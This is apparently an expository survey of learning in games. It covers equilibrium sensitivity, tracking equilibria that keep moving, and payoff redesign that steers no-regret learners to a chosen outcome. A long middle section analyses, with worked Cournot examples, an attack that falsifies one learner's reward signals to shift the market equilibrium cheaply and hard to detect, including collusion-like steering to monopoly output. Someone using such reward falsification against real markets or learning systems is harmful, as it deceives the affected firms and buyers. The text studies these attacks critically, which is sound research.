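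Equilibria in finite games can jump. Suppose hunting hare in the stag hunt gives a payoff of $h$ instead of 3. The mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter picks stag with probability $h/4$, changes smoothly as $h$ rises. The equilibrium where both hunt stag doesn't move until $h$ passes 4, when it disappears and both hunters switch to hare. *Extreme Equilibria* (2026) gives conditions under which an equilibrium of a finite game varies smoothly with small payoff changes: every unused action must be strictly worse than the ones in use, and the matrix of derivatives of the players' indifference equations must be invertible.

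### Weak pull and lost uniqueness

A constant cost error changes the slopes but not $J$, so it cannot weaken the pull toward equilibrium, but a disturbance that grows with output can. Suppose each firm can make at most 100 units and receives a volume bonus of $\tfrac{1}{2}k x_i^2$ on top of its profit. Firm $i$'s slope becomes $90 - (2-k)x_i - x_j$, and $\beta$ falls from 1 to $1 - k$.

With $k = 0.8$, each firm produces about 40.9 at the equilibrium. If firm 1 overestimates its cost by 9, its output drops to 16.4 and its rival's rises to 61.4. The equilibrium moves a Euclidean distance of about 32, nearly five times as far as the same error moves it without the bonus.

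At $k = 1$, both firms' slopes are $90 - x_1 - x_2$, so every split of 90 units between them is an equilibrium. If firm 1 overestimates its cost by one cent, the only one of these equilibria left is the one where it makes nothing and firm 2 makes 90. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2014) distinguishes such fragile cases from non-degenerate equilibria, which persist under any sufficiently small smooth change in the players' costs.

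With $k = 1.2$ there are three equilibria: both firms make 50, or either one makes 100 while the other shuts down. At (50, 50), the sensitivity formula still works but is misleading. It predicts that a cost error of 9 makes firm 1 produce 20 more units. The predicted point, (70, 25), is an equilibrium, but firms that adjust their output gradually will move away from it, toward one of the monopolies. The formula gives the new position of an equilibrium, but learners end up there only if their adjustments move them toward it.

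*The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) gives a general condition that limits how far a disturbance can move the equilibrium. It studies two learners that estimate their slopes through random trial moves. One learner obtains a signal about the other's trial moves and matches its own moves to that signal, which adds a false term to the other's slope estimates. If the fastest rate at which this term varies with the players' choices is below $\beta$, the disturbed game is still strongly monotone and has a unique equilibrium. The shift is then at most the size of the false term at the old equilibrium, divided by $\beta$ minus that rate. For the volume bonus, the rate is $k$ and the divisor is $1 - k$.

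The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so violating it doesn't prove that uniqueness is lost. Tang and colleagues also show that if the false term is zero at the old equilibrium and the disturbed game is still strongly monotone, the equilibrium does not move, however the term behaves elsewhere.

### Following an equilibrium that keeps moving

So far the disturbance has been constant, and learners have had time to settle. If demand or taxes change every week, the learners may never catch up. It is then useful to ask how closely their choices track the equilibrium as it moves.

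In the duopoly, suppose each firm changes its output every round by 0.1 times its profit slope, and rising taxes lower both equilibrium outputs by 0.3 per round. When both firms are off by the same amount, adjustment closes 30% of the gap per round. The gap settles at 1 unit per firm, because the firms then close 0.3 per round, as much as the equilibrium moves. If the taxes instead raise one firm's equilibrium output and lower the other's by 0.3 per round, adjustment closes only 10% of the gap per round, and the gap settles at 3. If the step size is $\gamma$ and the equilibrium moves at speed $s$ in the weakest direction, the gap settles at $s/(\gamma\beta)$.

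Larger steps shorten the lag, but they also magnify errors in the firms' slope estimates. If those errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared distance in the weakest direction is roughly

$$\frac{s^2}{\gamma^2\beta^2} + \frac{\gamma\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The best step size and the remaining mean squared distance both grow like $s^{2/3}$. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) proves a bound on the cumulative error of linear updates whose coefficients may change over time. The bound depends on the same quantities, namely the starting error, the noise and the movement of the equilibrium, and it holds as long as every update shrinks distances in one common norm.

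Duvocelle and colleagues treat strongly monotone games in general. They add up the squared distances between play and the current equilibrium over $T$ rounds and relate this tracking error to the equilibrium's total movement,

$$V(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_{t+1}^* - x_t^* \rVert.$$

When players observe noisy gradients and use step sizes suited to the speed of the drift, the tracking error provably grows no faster than $T^{2/3}V(T)^{1/3}$. If $V(T)$ is sublinear, the players' average distance from the equilibrium therefore tends to zero, even if the equilibrium never stops moving.

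The right step sizes depend on whether the disturbance fades. If the game converges to a strictly monotone limit, steps that shrink like $1/t$ bring play to the limit's equilibrium with probability 1, even if the disturbance fades as slowly as any negative power of $t$. In a game that keeps changing, these steps soon become too small for play to keep up. For example, when $V(T)$ grows like $T^{1/2}$, the steps that give the best bound shrink only like $t^{-1/6}$.

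Yan, Zhao and Zhou (2023), in *Fast Rates in Time-Varying Strongly Monotone Games*, improve the bound to about $1 + T^{1/3}V(T)^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. Each player runs several copies of a learning rule with different settings and gives more weight to those that have done best, so no player needs to know $V(T)$ or $\beta$ in advance. If the equilibrium moves a total of 1,000 units over a million rounds, the older bound allows a mean squared distance of 0.1 and the newer one 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. The comparison is a little unfair to the older result, because Yan and colleagues assume that players see their slopes exactly.

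They also tested their methods on a linear Cournot game in which the firms' marginal costs changed over time. Averaged over five runs, the tracking error was smaller than with plain gradient descent or the method of Duvocelle and colleagues, which was given the total movement in advance. They left open whether another method could improve on the new bound.

An equilibrium that moves in a few sudden switches is easier to track than the total size of its movement suggests. Suppose the earlier cost error of 9 moves the equilibrium from (30, 30) to (24, 33), and both firms adjust with steps of 0.1. Their squared distances from the new equilibrium add up to about 222 over the whole recovery, however long the game continues. For ten such switches, the total is about 2,220 if the firms have time to settle in between. Yan and colleagues prove more generally that, when slopes vary smoothly with the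 players' choices, the total error grows in proportion to the number of switches and does not otherwise depend on $T$.

No method can track an equilibrium that moves too fast and too unpredictably. Suppose a coin toss in every round decides whether firm 1's cost is 9 higher or 9 lower than usual, and both firms must choose their outputs before the toss. The equilibrium is then at (24, 33) or (36, 27). The best the firms can do on average is to stay at the midpoint, (30, 30), which is always 6.7 units from the equilibrium.

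Learners that use other rules or have less information can also track a moving equilibrium. *Convergence Analysis of the Best Response Algorithm for Time-Varying Games* (2023) studies players who best respond to one another's previous actions. It assumes monotonicity strong enough that these players converge exponentially fast when the game is fixed, unlike the four best-reply firms in the previous section. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (2024) shows that players who see only their own payoffs can track the equilibrium in games that are monotone but not strongly monotone, again when total movement is sublinear.

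If a game has many equilibria, "the distance to equilibrium" needs a new definition. For finite games that change from time to time, *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) compares the distribution of play between one change and the next with the set of equilibria for that period. *Equilibria in Motion* (2026) measures the distance to the nearest point of the current set, which would cover cases like the volume bonus with $k = 1$, where the equilibria form a line. For the systems it covers, this distance tends to zero if the speed at which the set moves and the size of any other disturbance, averaged over each unit of time, both tend to zero. The paper also proves that no weaker condition on speed alone would be enough.

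## Falsifying the rewards of a single learner

A cost error of 9 at firm 1 moves the duopoly from (30, 30) to (24, 33). Someone with access to firm 1's profit figures could create that error by subtracting 9 from the reported profit for every unit the firm makes. Once the firms have settled, the attacker has to keep subtracting 216 every round. Yao and colleagues found a way to move the firms to the same point and hold them there with falsifications that shrink to zero.

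### A shifted reward function

Their method, the single-agent utility shifting attack, changes the reported rewards of one learner, the victim, and leaves everyone else's alone. Let $BR_k(x_{-k})$ be the victim's true best reply to the others. The attacker chooses a shift $\delta$ and reports rewards from the function

$$\tilde u_k(x_k, x_{-k}) = u_k(x_k + \delta, x_{-k}) + \Delta(x_{-k}).$$

The first term slides the victim's payoff curve sideways, so that its best reply drops from $BR_k$ to $BR_k - \delta$. The second term raises or lowers the whole curve by an amount that depends only on what the others do. It has no effect on the victim's payoff slope and therefore none on the equilibrium, which leaves the attacker free to set it as cheaply as possible:

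$$\Delta(x_{-k}) = u_k(BR_k - \delta, x_{-k}) - u_k(BR_k, x_{-k}).$$

With this choice, the reported reward equals the true reward whenever the victim plays its shifted best reply.

In the duopoly, firm 1's profit falls short of its maximum by the square of its distance from its best reply. Let $e = x_1 - (BR_1 - \delta)$ be its distance from the *shifted* best reply. The true shortfall is then $(e - \delta)^2$ and the reported one is $e^2 + \delta^2$, so the falsification in a round is

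$$c = \tilde u_1 - u_1 = (e-\delta)^2 - e^2 - \delta^2 = -2\delta e.$$

Take $\delta = 4.5$. Firm 1 now learns to play $40.5 - \tfrac12 x_2$, firm 2 still plays $45 - \tfrac12 x_1$, and the two lines meet at (24, 33). At the old equilibrium, firm 1's shifted best reply is 25.5. Its output of 30 is 4.5 above that, so the attacker subtracts 40.5 from its reward. At (24, 33) the attacker changes nothing. The table shows the rewards firm 1 would see at different outputs while firm 2 produces 33.

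| Output of firm 1 | True profit | Falsification | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 740 | +36 | 776 |
| 24 | 792 | 0 | 792 |
| 28.5 | 812.25 | −40.5 | 771.75 |
| 33 | 792 | −81 | 711 |

Firm 1 could really earn 812.25 by making 28.5 units, but whenever it tries that, the figures tell it that it has done worse.

We can also write the falsification as $-9x_1 + (364.5 - 4.5x_2)$. The first part is the same fake cost of 9 per unit as in the expensive attack. The second is a fake rebate that depends only on the rival's output. At (24, 33) the rebate is 216, which cancels the fake cost.

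If both firms follow their reported profit slopes in steps of 0.1, starting from (30, 30), the falsifications add up to 270 however long the run lasts. The attack with larger falsifications reaches that total in its first round.

A learner with bandit feedback doesn't know the slope of its reward function and has to experiment, so the attacker never completely stops falsifying its rewards. If firm 1 tries making 23 and 25 units while its rival makes 33, its true profits are 782 and 800, so it should expand. The attacker adds 9 to the first figure and subtracts 9 from the second. Firm 1 then observes a profit of 791 both times and sees no reason to change its output. The attacker's changes shrink as the firm's experiments get smaller.

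### The theorem and its assumptions

Yao and colleagues prove that this works far beyond the duopoly. Their main theorem has two parts. First, the learners converge to a point $\tilde x^*$ whose distance from the old equilibrium satisfies

$$\lVert \tilde x^* - x^* \rVert \ge \frac{\beta \lVert\delta\rVert}{\sup \rho(H)},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of payoff-gradient derivatives (called $J$ in the previous section), $\rho(H)$ is its spectral norm, the most by which it can stretch a vector, and the supremum runs over the straight line between the two equilibria. Second, the expected total falsification over $T$ rounds is at most

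$$C_0\, T^{\,1 - \frac{p\alpha}{p+1}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learners' convergence rate, and $p$ is the power to which the distance to equilibrium is raised before averaging. The expected $p$-th power of this distance shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-p\alpha}$. Most known results use $p = 2$, the mean squared distance.

The theorem needs the following conditions:

- The game is strongly monotone with strength $\beta$, and payoffs are bounded.
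- The victim's payoff curve doesn't change shape too quickly. Sliding it by $\delta$ can weaken the pull toward equilibrium by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert$, where the constant $L$ measures how fast the curvature varies, and the attacker must keep $\lVert\delta\rVert$ below $\beta/L$.
- Each player's payoff changes at a bounded rate as its own action changes, and the victim's best reply changes at a bounded rate as the others' actions change.
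- The learners converge at rate $\alpha$ in the falsified game as well as in the original one. They need not all use the same algorithm.
- The attacker knows the victim's true payoff function in full, sees everybody's actions in each round, and alters the reward afterwards.

In a Cournot game with linear demand, profit curves are parabolas. Their curvature is constant, so $L$ is zero and any $\delta$ preserves strong monotonicity. The second condition does limit $\delta$ in a Tullock contest, where players spend effort to win a prize and a player's chance of winning rises with its share of the total effort. With $n$ players, Yao and colleagues have to restrict $\delta$ to the order of $1/n$, and the shift they can guarantee is only of order $n^{-5/2}$.

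The proof of the first part uses the gap between each player's true best reply and its actual choice. At the old equilibrium all the gaps are zero. At the new one, the victim's gap is $\delta$ and the others' are still zero. The gaps change at a limited rate as the players' choices change, so the two equilibria must be at least a certain distance apart. In the duopoly, a move of size 1 changes the gaps by at most 1.5, so producing a gap of 4.5 takes a move of at least 3. The theorem replaces 1.5 with the cruder bound $\rho(H)/\beta = 3$, so it guarantees a shift of only $4.5/3 = 1.5$, while the actual shift is 6.7.

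For the second part, they show that the falsification in any round is at most a constant times the learners' distance from the new equilibrium. That distance shrinks over time, because the falsified game is itself strongly monotone and the learners are good at finding equilibria in such games. They then split the possible outcomes of each round by whether the learners are close to the new equilibrium. When the learners are close, the falsification is small, and when they are still far away, the proof assumes the largest possible falsification. Balancing the contributions of these two cases gives an expected falsification of order $t^{-p\alpha/(p+1)}$ in round $t$, and summing over the rounds gives the theorem's budget.

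The split gives away more than it needs to. If the falsification is at most a constant times the distance, then its expected value is at most the same constant times the *expected* distance, which shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-\alpha}$ whenever $p \ge 1$. The total is then at most of order $T^{1-\alpha}$. For the two methods that learn from profits alone, with $p = 2$, this gives:

| Learners | $\alpha$ | Budget in the theorem | Budget from the shorter argument |
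|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues | 1/4 | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |
| Bravo and colleagues | 1/6 | $T^{8/9}$ | $T^{5/6}$ |

Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the first row falls from 100,000 to about 32,000 and the second from about 215,000 to 100,000. By both measures, learners that converge faster can be misled with less falsification.

An attacker who only wants to slow the learners down needs a smaller budget. Yao and colleagues consider one who falsifies rewards for the initial rounds and then stops. Against learners with $\alpha = 1/4$, attacking for the first $T^{3/4}$ rounds takes a budget of order $T^{5/8}$, according to the theorem. The sum of squared distances from the true equilibrium is then at least of order $T^{3/4}$, compared with order $T^{1/2}$ without the attack.

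### A missing condition

Both parts of the proof also rely on something that the theorem doesn't list, namely that the choices involved lie strictly inside their permitted ranges. Recall the market in which firm 2's cost is 100 and it makes nothing while firm 1 makes 45. If an attacker applies $\delta = 4.5$ to firm 2, the firm sees even less reason to produce and stays at zero. The equilibrium doesn't move at all, although the theorem promises a shift of at least 1.5. A small push in the other direction also fails, just as a small subsidy did. (In their related result on deceptive exploration, Tang and colleagues explicitly assume an interior equilibrium when they show that the equilibrium must shift.)

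The budget runs into trouble when the shifted best reply is a negative quantity. The victim can't follow the falsified figures all the way and stops at zero, so its distance from the shifted best reply never closes and the falsification never fades. In the duopoly this happens when $\delta$ exceeds 22.5. With $n$ identical firms, the limit is

$$\delta = \frac{a-c}{2nb},$$

which gets smaller as firms join the market. With nine firms in the running example it is 5.

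An attacker can repair this second failure. The rebate $\Delta$ doesn't affect where the learners settle, so the attacker can recalculate it to make the falsification zero at the best output the victim can choose, rather than at an impossible one. The victim still shuts down, and the attacker's cost again shrinks as it does so. Yao and colleagues note that the attack is well defined only if the payoff function is extended beyond the permitted range, and say that any concave extension will do. Even with such an extension, their formula for $\Delta$ still makes the falsification zero at the impossible output.

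### More firms and more victims

For the $n$-firm Cournot game, the guaranteed shift is $\delta/(n+1)$, and Yao and colleagues conclude that attacking one agent achieves less in a large market. This is true of the market as a whole, but the victim's loss of output grows with $n$. The attack has the same effect as a cost error of $2b\delta$, so as long as every firm keeps producing, the victim's output falls by $2\delta n/(n+1)$ and each rival's rises by $2\delta/(n+1)$. The table uses the running example with $\delta = 4.5$.

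| Firms | Fall in victim's output | Rise in each rival's output | Rise in price | Total shift (distance) | Guaranteed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 7.8 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.5 | 0.45 |

As $n$ grows, the distance between the old and new equilibria increases toward $2\delta$, while the guarantee shrinks toward zero. The effect on the rivals and the price weakens, as it did with the cost errors in the previous section.

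Attacking a single firm also limits where the market can end up, because all the other firms still play their true best replies. In the duopoly, the reachable points lie on a line through (30, 30), along which firm 2 produces half a unit more for every unit firm 1 cuts.

If the attacker can falsify everyone's rewards, that restriction disappears. Yao and colleagues prove for Cournot games that a suitable choice of shifts moves the equilibrium in any direction, with the same kind of sublinear budget for each victim. The recipe is simple: to hold the firms at a given profile, set each firm's $\delta_i$ to the gap between its true best reply and its target. (Their published formula for the resulting shift has the wrong sign, since a positive $\delta$ lowers a firm's output, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.)

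For example, an attacker could make the two firms settle on the joint-profit maximum, an output of 22.5 each. The true best reply to 22.5 is 33.75, so the attacker must shift each firm's best reply by 11.25. A firm that tried 33.75 would earn about 1,139 but see a reported profit of 886. It would then return to 22.5, where its reported profit of 1,012.5 is accurate. The firms would end up charging the monopoly price without any agreement, and in the limit the profits they recorded would be accurate.

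Attacking a single learner already produces a shift of order 1. Yao and colleagues say that attacking everyone increases the shift from order $1/n$ to order 1, but order $1/n$ is only what they can guarantee for a single victim. The gains from attacking everyone are in the direction of the shift and its effect on the price. With nine firms, falsifying one firm's profits with $\delta = 4.5$ raises the price by 0.9, and falsifying all nine firms' profits raises it by 8.1.

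Outside Cournot games, they offer an approximation that follows the sensitivity formula from the previous section. An attacker with one victim can use it to predict the direction of the shift, but must know the derivatives of all the players' payoff slopes, far more than the basic attack requires.

### The simulated markets

To test the attack, Yao and colleagues simulated Cournot markets with 10, 50 and 100 firms, in which the price is $10 - 0.05Q$, each unit costs 1 and each firm can make up to 50 units. The firms learned with the method of Ba and colleagues, at settings that give convergence rates of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The attacker falsified firm 1's profits with $\delta = 10$. Yao and colleagues ran 20 simulations of each case, each lasting roughly 17,500 rounds.

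Without the attack, the firms kept getting closer to the equilibrium. Under attack, their distance from it levelled off. The final distance was smaller in markets with more firms. Total falsification grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and it was smallest for the fastest learners. Results were similar in markets with unequal costs and for firms using the method of Bravo and colleagues, although with that method the final distance showed no clear trend with the number of firms.

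With this choice of $\delta$, total falsification in the experiment should eventually grow in proportion to $T$. With ten firms, each produces about 16.4 units at the original equilibrium, and the formula for interior equilibria puts the victim's shifted output at $-20/11$, or about $-1.8$. Output can't be negative, so the victim stops at zero and the nine others produce 18 each. The victim's true best reply to them is 9 and its shifted best reply is $-1$, so the attacker has to keep subtracting 1 from the victim's observed profit in every round. The victim therefore sees a steady loss, although it produces nothing and its true profit is zero. With 50 or 100 firms, the permanent falsification is 8.2 or 9.1 per round.

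An appendix describes what seems to be the same experiment but gives $\delta$ the opposite sign, as $-10$, which pushes the victim to produce more. The predicted outcome is then quite different. With ten firms, the victim makes 34.5 units and each of the others 14.5, all well inside the permitted range, and the falsification does fade.

| Firms | Shift with $\delta = 10$ | Permanent falsification per round with $\delta = 10$ | Shift with $\delta = -10$ |
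|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.1 | 1.0 | 19.0 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 9.1 | 19.9 |

The reported results don't establish whether the attack used $-10$ or $+10$. According to the appendix, the attack lowers social welfare. If social welfare means the firms' total profit, this fits $-10$, since with ten firms $-10$ lowers total profit from about 134 to 120, while $+10$ would raise it to about 146. But the shift should shrink as the number of firms grows only for $+10$, and then only because a firm in a larger market has less output to lose. The larger markets may simply not have settled after 17,500 rounds.

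The slow growth of total falsification doesn't help either. A permanent falsification of 1 per round would add a straight-line component of only 17,500 over the whole run, which would be hard to see in the plot for ten firms, where the largest total is around 400,000.

That total averages about 23 per round, compared with the victim's true equilibrium profit of about 13, which is large for a budget that Yao and colleagues call "imperceptible". The average falls over time, but it was still substantial for the slowest learners in these runs.

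### What the attacker needs

Yao and colleagues study a single victim because, they say, one learner is easier to reach than all of them. The attacker also doesn't need to know the other players' payoffs or anyone's learning algorithm. In a Cournot market, an attacker that knows the demand curve doesn't even need to watch the rivals, because it can calculate their total output from the price and the victim's output.

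The assumption that the attacker fully knows the victim's payoff function looks like the least realistic one. Yao and colleagues name it as a limitation and suggest that future attackers might learn the function by watching the victim play. In the duopoly, though, the attacker needs this knowledge mainly to keep costs down. If it overestimates firm 1's true best reply by one unit, the fake cost per unit is still 9, so the firms still settle at (24, 33). Only the rebate is wrong, so the attacker adds 9 to firm 1's profit in every round instead of nothing. An attacker that doesn't know the payoff function can therefore move the equilibrium just as far, but its total cost grows in proportion to $T$.

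The budget also depends on the learners experimenting less over time. If both firms keep varying their output by one unit in either direction, the average falsification in the duopoly stays at about 9 per round, which is still far less than 216.

The attacker needs lasting access even when there is little to falsify, because it must correct the figures whenever firm 1 tries a different output. If firm 1 saw a few true results, it would start to expand again. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same principle to games with states, where an attacker should leave agents alone while they do what it wants, since otherwise its total interference grows in proportion to $T$. The paper also proves that attacks on rewards alone have limited power in such games if the falsified average rewards must stay within the original bounds. An attacker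 who exceeds those bounds is easier to detect.

The attack on one Cournot firm is harder to detect. At (24, 33), an auditor who compared firm 1's reported profit with its bank balance would find that they agree. To expose the attack, the firm would have to produce a clearly different quantity, such as 28.5, and check the reported profit against an independent record. A firm that can compute its profit from the price and its own costs could do this at any time, so the attack is best suited to learners that receive their reward only as a number from an outside source.

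The victim isn't always worse off. With $\delta = -4.5$, the duopoly moves to (36, 27), the point at which firm 1 profited from underestimating its own cost. Buyers gain about 185 from the lower price, and the two firms together lose 99. This illustrates, on a small scale, Yao and colleagues' remark that a benevolent planner could steer a whole system to a better outcome by giving incentives to a single agent.

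A planner who uses real money instead of false figures must be able to charge as well as pay. On the way to (36, 27), firm 1 would have to pay 40.5 in the first round for producing too little. At (36, 27), it could earn 20.25 more by cutting its output to 31.5, and only the prospect of another charge stops it. A planner who could only make payments would have to offer firm 1 at least 20.25 every round to keep it there.

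## Changing payoffs so that learners settle on a chosen outcome

A planner who can only pay firm 1 has to keep paying because (36, 27) isn't an equilibrium of the original game. If the target were an equilibrium, a promise to pay might be enough, and the planner might rarely have to pay. This is easiest to see in finite games, where we can write the payoffs in a table and a designer picks one cell as the target. The calculations are the same whether the designer is a regulator who wants people to cooperate or a criminal who wants to rig a market.

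### Promises that cost nothing

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study a designer who can't change the rules, forbid actions or charge anyone. The designer can only promise extra payments that depend on what the players do, and the players trust it to keep its word. Beyond this trust, they assume only that no player uses a dominated action, meaning one that some other action always matches and sometimes beats.

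In their opening example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent that has a provider to itself gets 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one, and sharing halves these payoffs. The designer wants the agents to choose different providers. It promises 10 to agent 1 if both choose the fast provider, and 10 to agent 2 if both choose the slow one.

| | Agent 2 chooses fast | Agent 2 chooses slow |
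|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses fast** | 3 + 10, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 chooses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 + 10 |

The fast provider is now better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does, and the slow provider is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does. The agents end up in the top right cell, where the designer owes nothing.

The promises of 10 are larger and riskier than they need to be. If the agents made a side deal to choose the fast provider together, they would collect 16 between them instead of 10. Promises of slightly more than 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2 would guide their separate choices just as well, and they would then gain nothing from a side deal.

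For a general target $z$, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest price is

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[u_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - u_i(z_i, z_{-i})\big],$$

which is the sum of what each player could gain by leaving the target alone. The designer has to match these gains, because it pays them in the cell where the players end up. Promises in all the other cells are free, since nobody goes there. The price is zero exactly when the target is a Nash equilibrium.

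In the stag hunt from the first section, it is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, so the price of that outcome is zero. Suppose the designer promises 4 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Stag then yields 4 whatever the other hunter does, while hare yields 3. Both therefore hunt stag, and the designer pays nothing because neither hunts it alone.

### Learners need time to respond

Learners don't know at first which actions are dominated, so they will sometimes hunt hare and the designer will sometimes have to pay. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that the players are no-regret learners when payments count as part of their reward.

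In the stag hunt, this assumption limits how much the designer pays. With the promise, a hunter loses exactly 1 each time it chooses hare, so its regret equals the number of rounds in which it hunts hare. If each hunter has a regret of 50 after 10,000 rounds, each has hunted hare 50 times. At most 100 rounds therefore had a lone stag hunter, and the designer has paid at most 400, or 0.04 per round.

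The promise works so well here because stag is strictly better in every case. At some equilibria a player is indifferent between the target action and another one, and low regret then doesn't stop it from drifting away. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a small bonus. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a player receives nothing if it leaves its target action, $\alpha$ if everyone is on target, and $1 + \alpha$ if it is on target and someone else isn't. (This $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, not a convergence rate.) The target action is then better by at least $\alpha$ whatever the others do. A large bonus makes the players comply sooner but costs money in every round. The average payment is at most about

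$$\alpha + \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is proportional to the players' average regret. The best choice is $\alpha = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average payment then shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, and total payments are at most of order $T^{3/4}$. The guarantee is slow to become useful. For two players whose regret is $\sqrt{T}$, Zhang and colleagues' theorem allows an average payment of 0.57 per player after 10,000 rounds, and 0.06 after 100 million.

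The total payment has to grow with $T$ because no fixed budget works against every group of no-regret learners. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a coordination game, but the same argument works for the stag hunt. Suppose both hunters are hunting hare and the designer has a total budget of 300. To give either hunter a reason to switch, the designer must promise more than 3 to a lone stag hunter. Whenever it makes such an offer, one hunter switches and collects the money while the other keeps hunting hare. The budget runs out after fewer than 100 of these rounds, and both hunt hare from then on. The reward they gave up along the way is bounded, so their average regret still tends to zero.

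These learners are deliberately awkward, and steering ordinary ones can require much smaller payments. Suppose each hunter sees after every round what both actions would have earned, and chooses them with probabilities proportional to $e^{S/\sqrt{t}}$, where $S$ is an action's total reward over the first $t$ rounds. This is a version of multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret method. With the promise of 4, stag's total reward exceeds hare's by exactly $t$ after $t$ rounds, so the odds of choosing hare are $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$. Hunters who start at 50–50 will each hunt hare about twice on average, however long the game lasts, and the designer can expect to pay less than 16 in total. Without the promise, the same hunters would end up hunting hare.

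When the promise begins also matters. If the hunters have already spent 1,000 rounds at hare, a learner that adds up all its past rewards puts hare's total 3,000 above stag's. With the promise of 4, that lead shrinks by only 1 per round, so hunters can stay at hare for another 3,000 rounds without any regret. A promise of 5 would halve the delay. The designer pays nothing during the wait, since nobody hunts stag alone, but a designer who stops after 2,000 rounds would wrongly conclude that the promise doesn't work.

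Payments alone can't always lead learners to a mixed equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues consider two players who each get 1 if their choices match and lose 1 if they don't, and a designer who wants them to randomise evenly. Learners who settle on a matching pair have no regret, and the designer can dislodge them only with payments that don't shrink over time. The designer can solve this by also drawing an action at random for each player and recommending it privately. Following the advice is then a pure strategy, so the earlier method applies.

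Games with several moves are harder for a designer who sees only the moves the players actually make. A player may need compensation in a situation that arises so rarely that the designer has to offer a very large payment. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed cap on payments per round is enough for all such games. If the cap can grow like $T^{1/8}$, the average payment shrinks like $T^{-1/8}$. In most of the games they simulated, though, the learners reached the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds with a cap of 8 or less.

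### When the target is not an equilibrium

Consider a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always better for each player, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Suppose a player whose opponent cooperates gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. By Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, inducing mutual cooperation then costs an outside party $5 - 3 = 2$ per player in every round.

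The designer can't pay less for cooperation just because the players are learning. Suppose both players cooperate in nearly every round and each receives an average payment of $m$. A player who had always defected would have earned at least 5 per round instead of $3 + m$. Its regret therefore grows by at least about $2 - m$ per round, which is impossible for a no-regret learner unless $m$ is at least 2. Over 10,000 rounds, the designer pays the two players about 40,000 in total.

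If the designer can subtract from payoffs as well as add to them, it can take 3 from anyone who defects alone and give 2 to anyone who cooperates alone.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Defects** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better by 1 in every case, and the designer changes nothing when both players cooperate. If each player has a regret of 50 after 10,000 rounds, each has defected 50 times. The designer has therefore changed payoffs in at most 100 rounds, by 5 each time, for a total of at most 500. If these changes are real transfers, the designer has earned 1 in each of those rounds.

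*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) gives the recipe for this design. The designer leaves the payoffs in the target cell alone and changes the others so that each player's target action is strictly better whatever the other players do. If it is better by $g$, a player with regret $R$ plays another action at most $R/g$ times. The designer's total cost is then of the same order as regret, which is $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds for standard methods. This holds for any target whose payoffs lie strictly inside the permitted range.

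These results are consistent with the claim, which Yao and colleagues repeat, that steering learners to a non-equilibrium outcome requires total payments proportional to $T$, because that claim covers only designers who can add to payoffs but not deduct from them. Such a designer has to put the incentive in the target cell, where the players spend their time, and so keeps paying it. If deductions are allowed, the designer can instead put the incentive in the cells the players avoid, as the shifted-reward attack on firm 1 does.

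The cost of getting learners to settle on a non-equilibrium outcome therefore depends mostly on whether the designer can deduct from their payoffs. A tax authority, a platform that withholds fees, or an attacker who falsifies reward signals can do this, but a sponsor usually can't. A sponsor might hand out a bonus at the start of each round and take it back from defectors, but cooperators would keep theirs, so the sponsor would again pay 2 per player.

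A designer can still benefit from paying agents forever. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, give the designer its own payoff and subtract what it pays. If cooperation is worth 10 more per round to the designer than defection, paying 4 per round to secure it leaves the designer 6 better off. They also calculate the best average result that a designer using only payments and signals can guarantee against no-regret players.

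### Simulated redesigns

Ma and colleagues tested their designs on players who used EXP3.P, a no-regret method for learners with bandit feedback. They ran each case five times and measured how much the design changed the payoffs for the combination of actions the players chose.

| Game and target | On target, 10,000 rounds | On target, 10 million rounds | Cost per round, 10,000 rounds | Cost per round, 10 million rounds |
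|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, both cooperate | 85% | 99% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Volunteer's dilemma, all three volunteer | 60% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Shared pasture, 10 sheep each | 41% | 98% | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, rock against paper | 34% | 88% | 1.7 | 0.40 |

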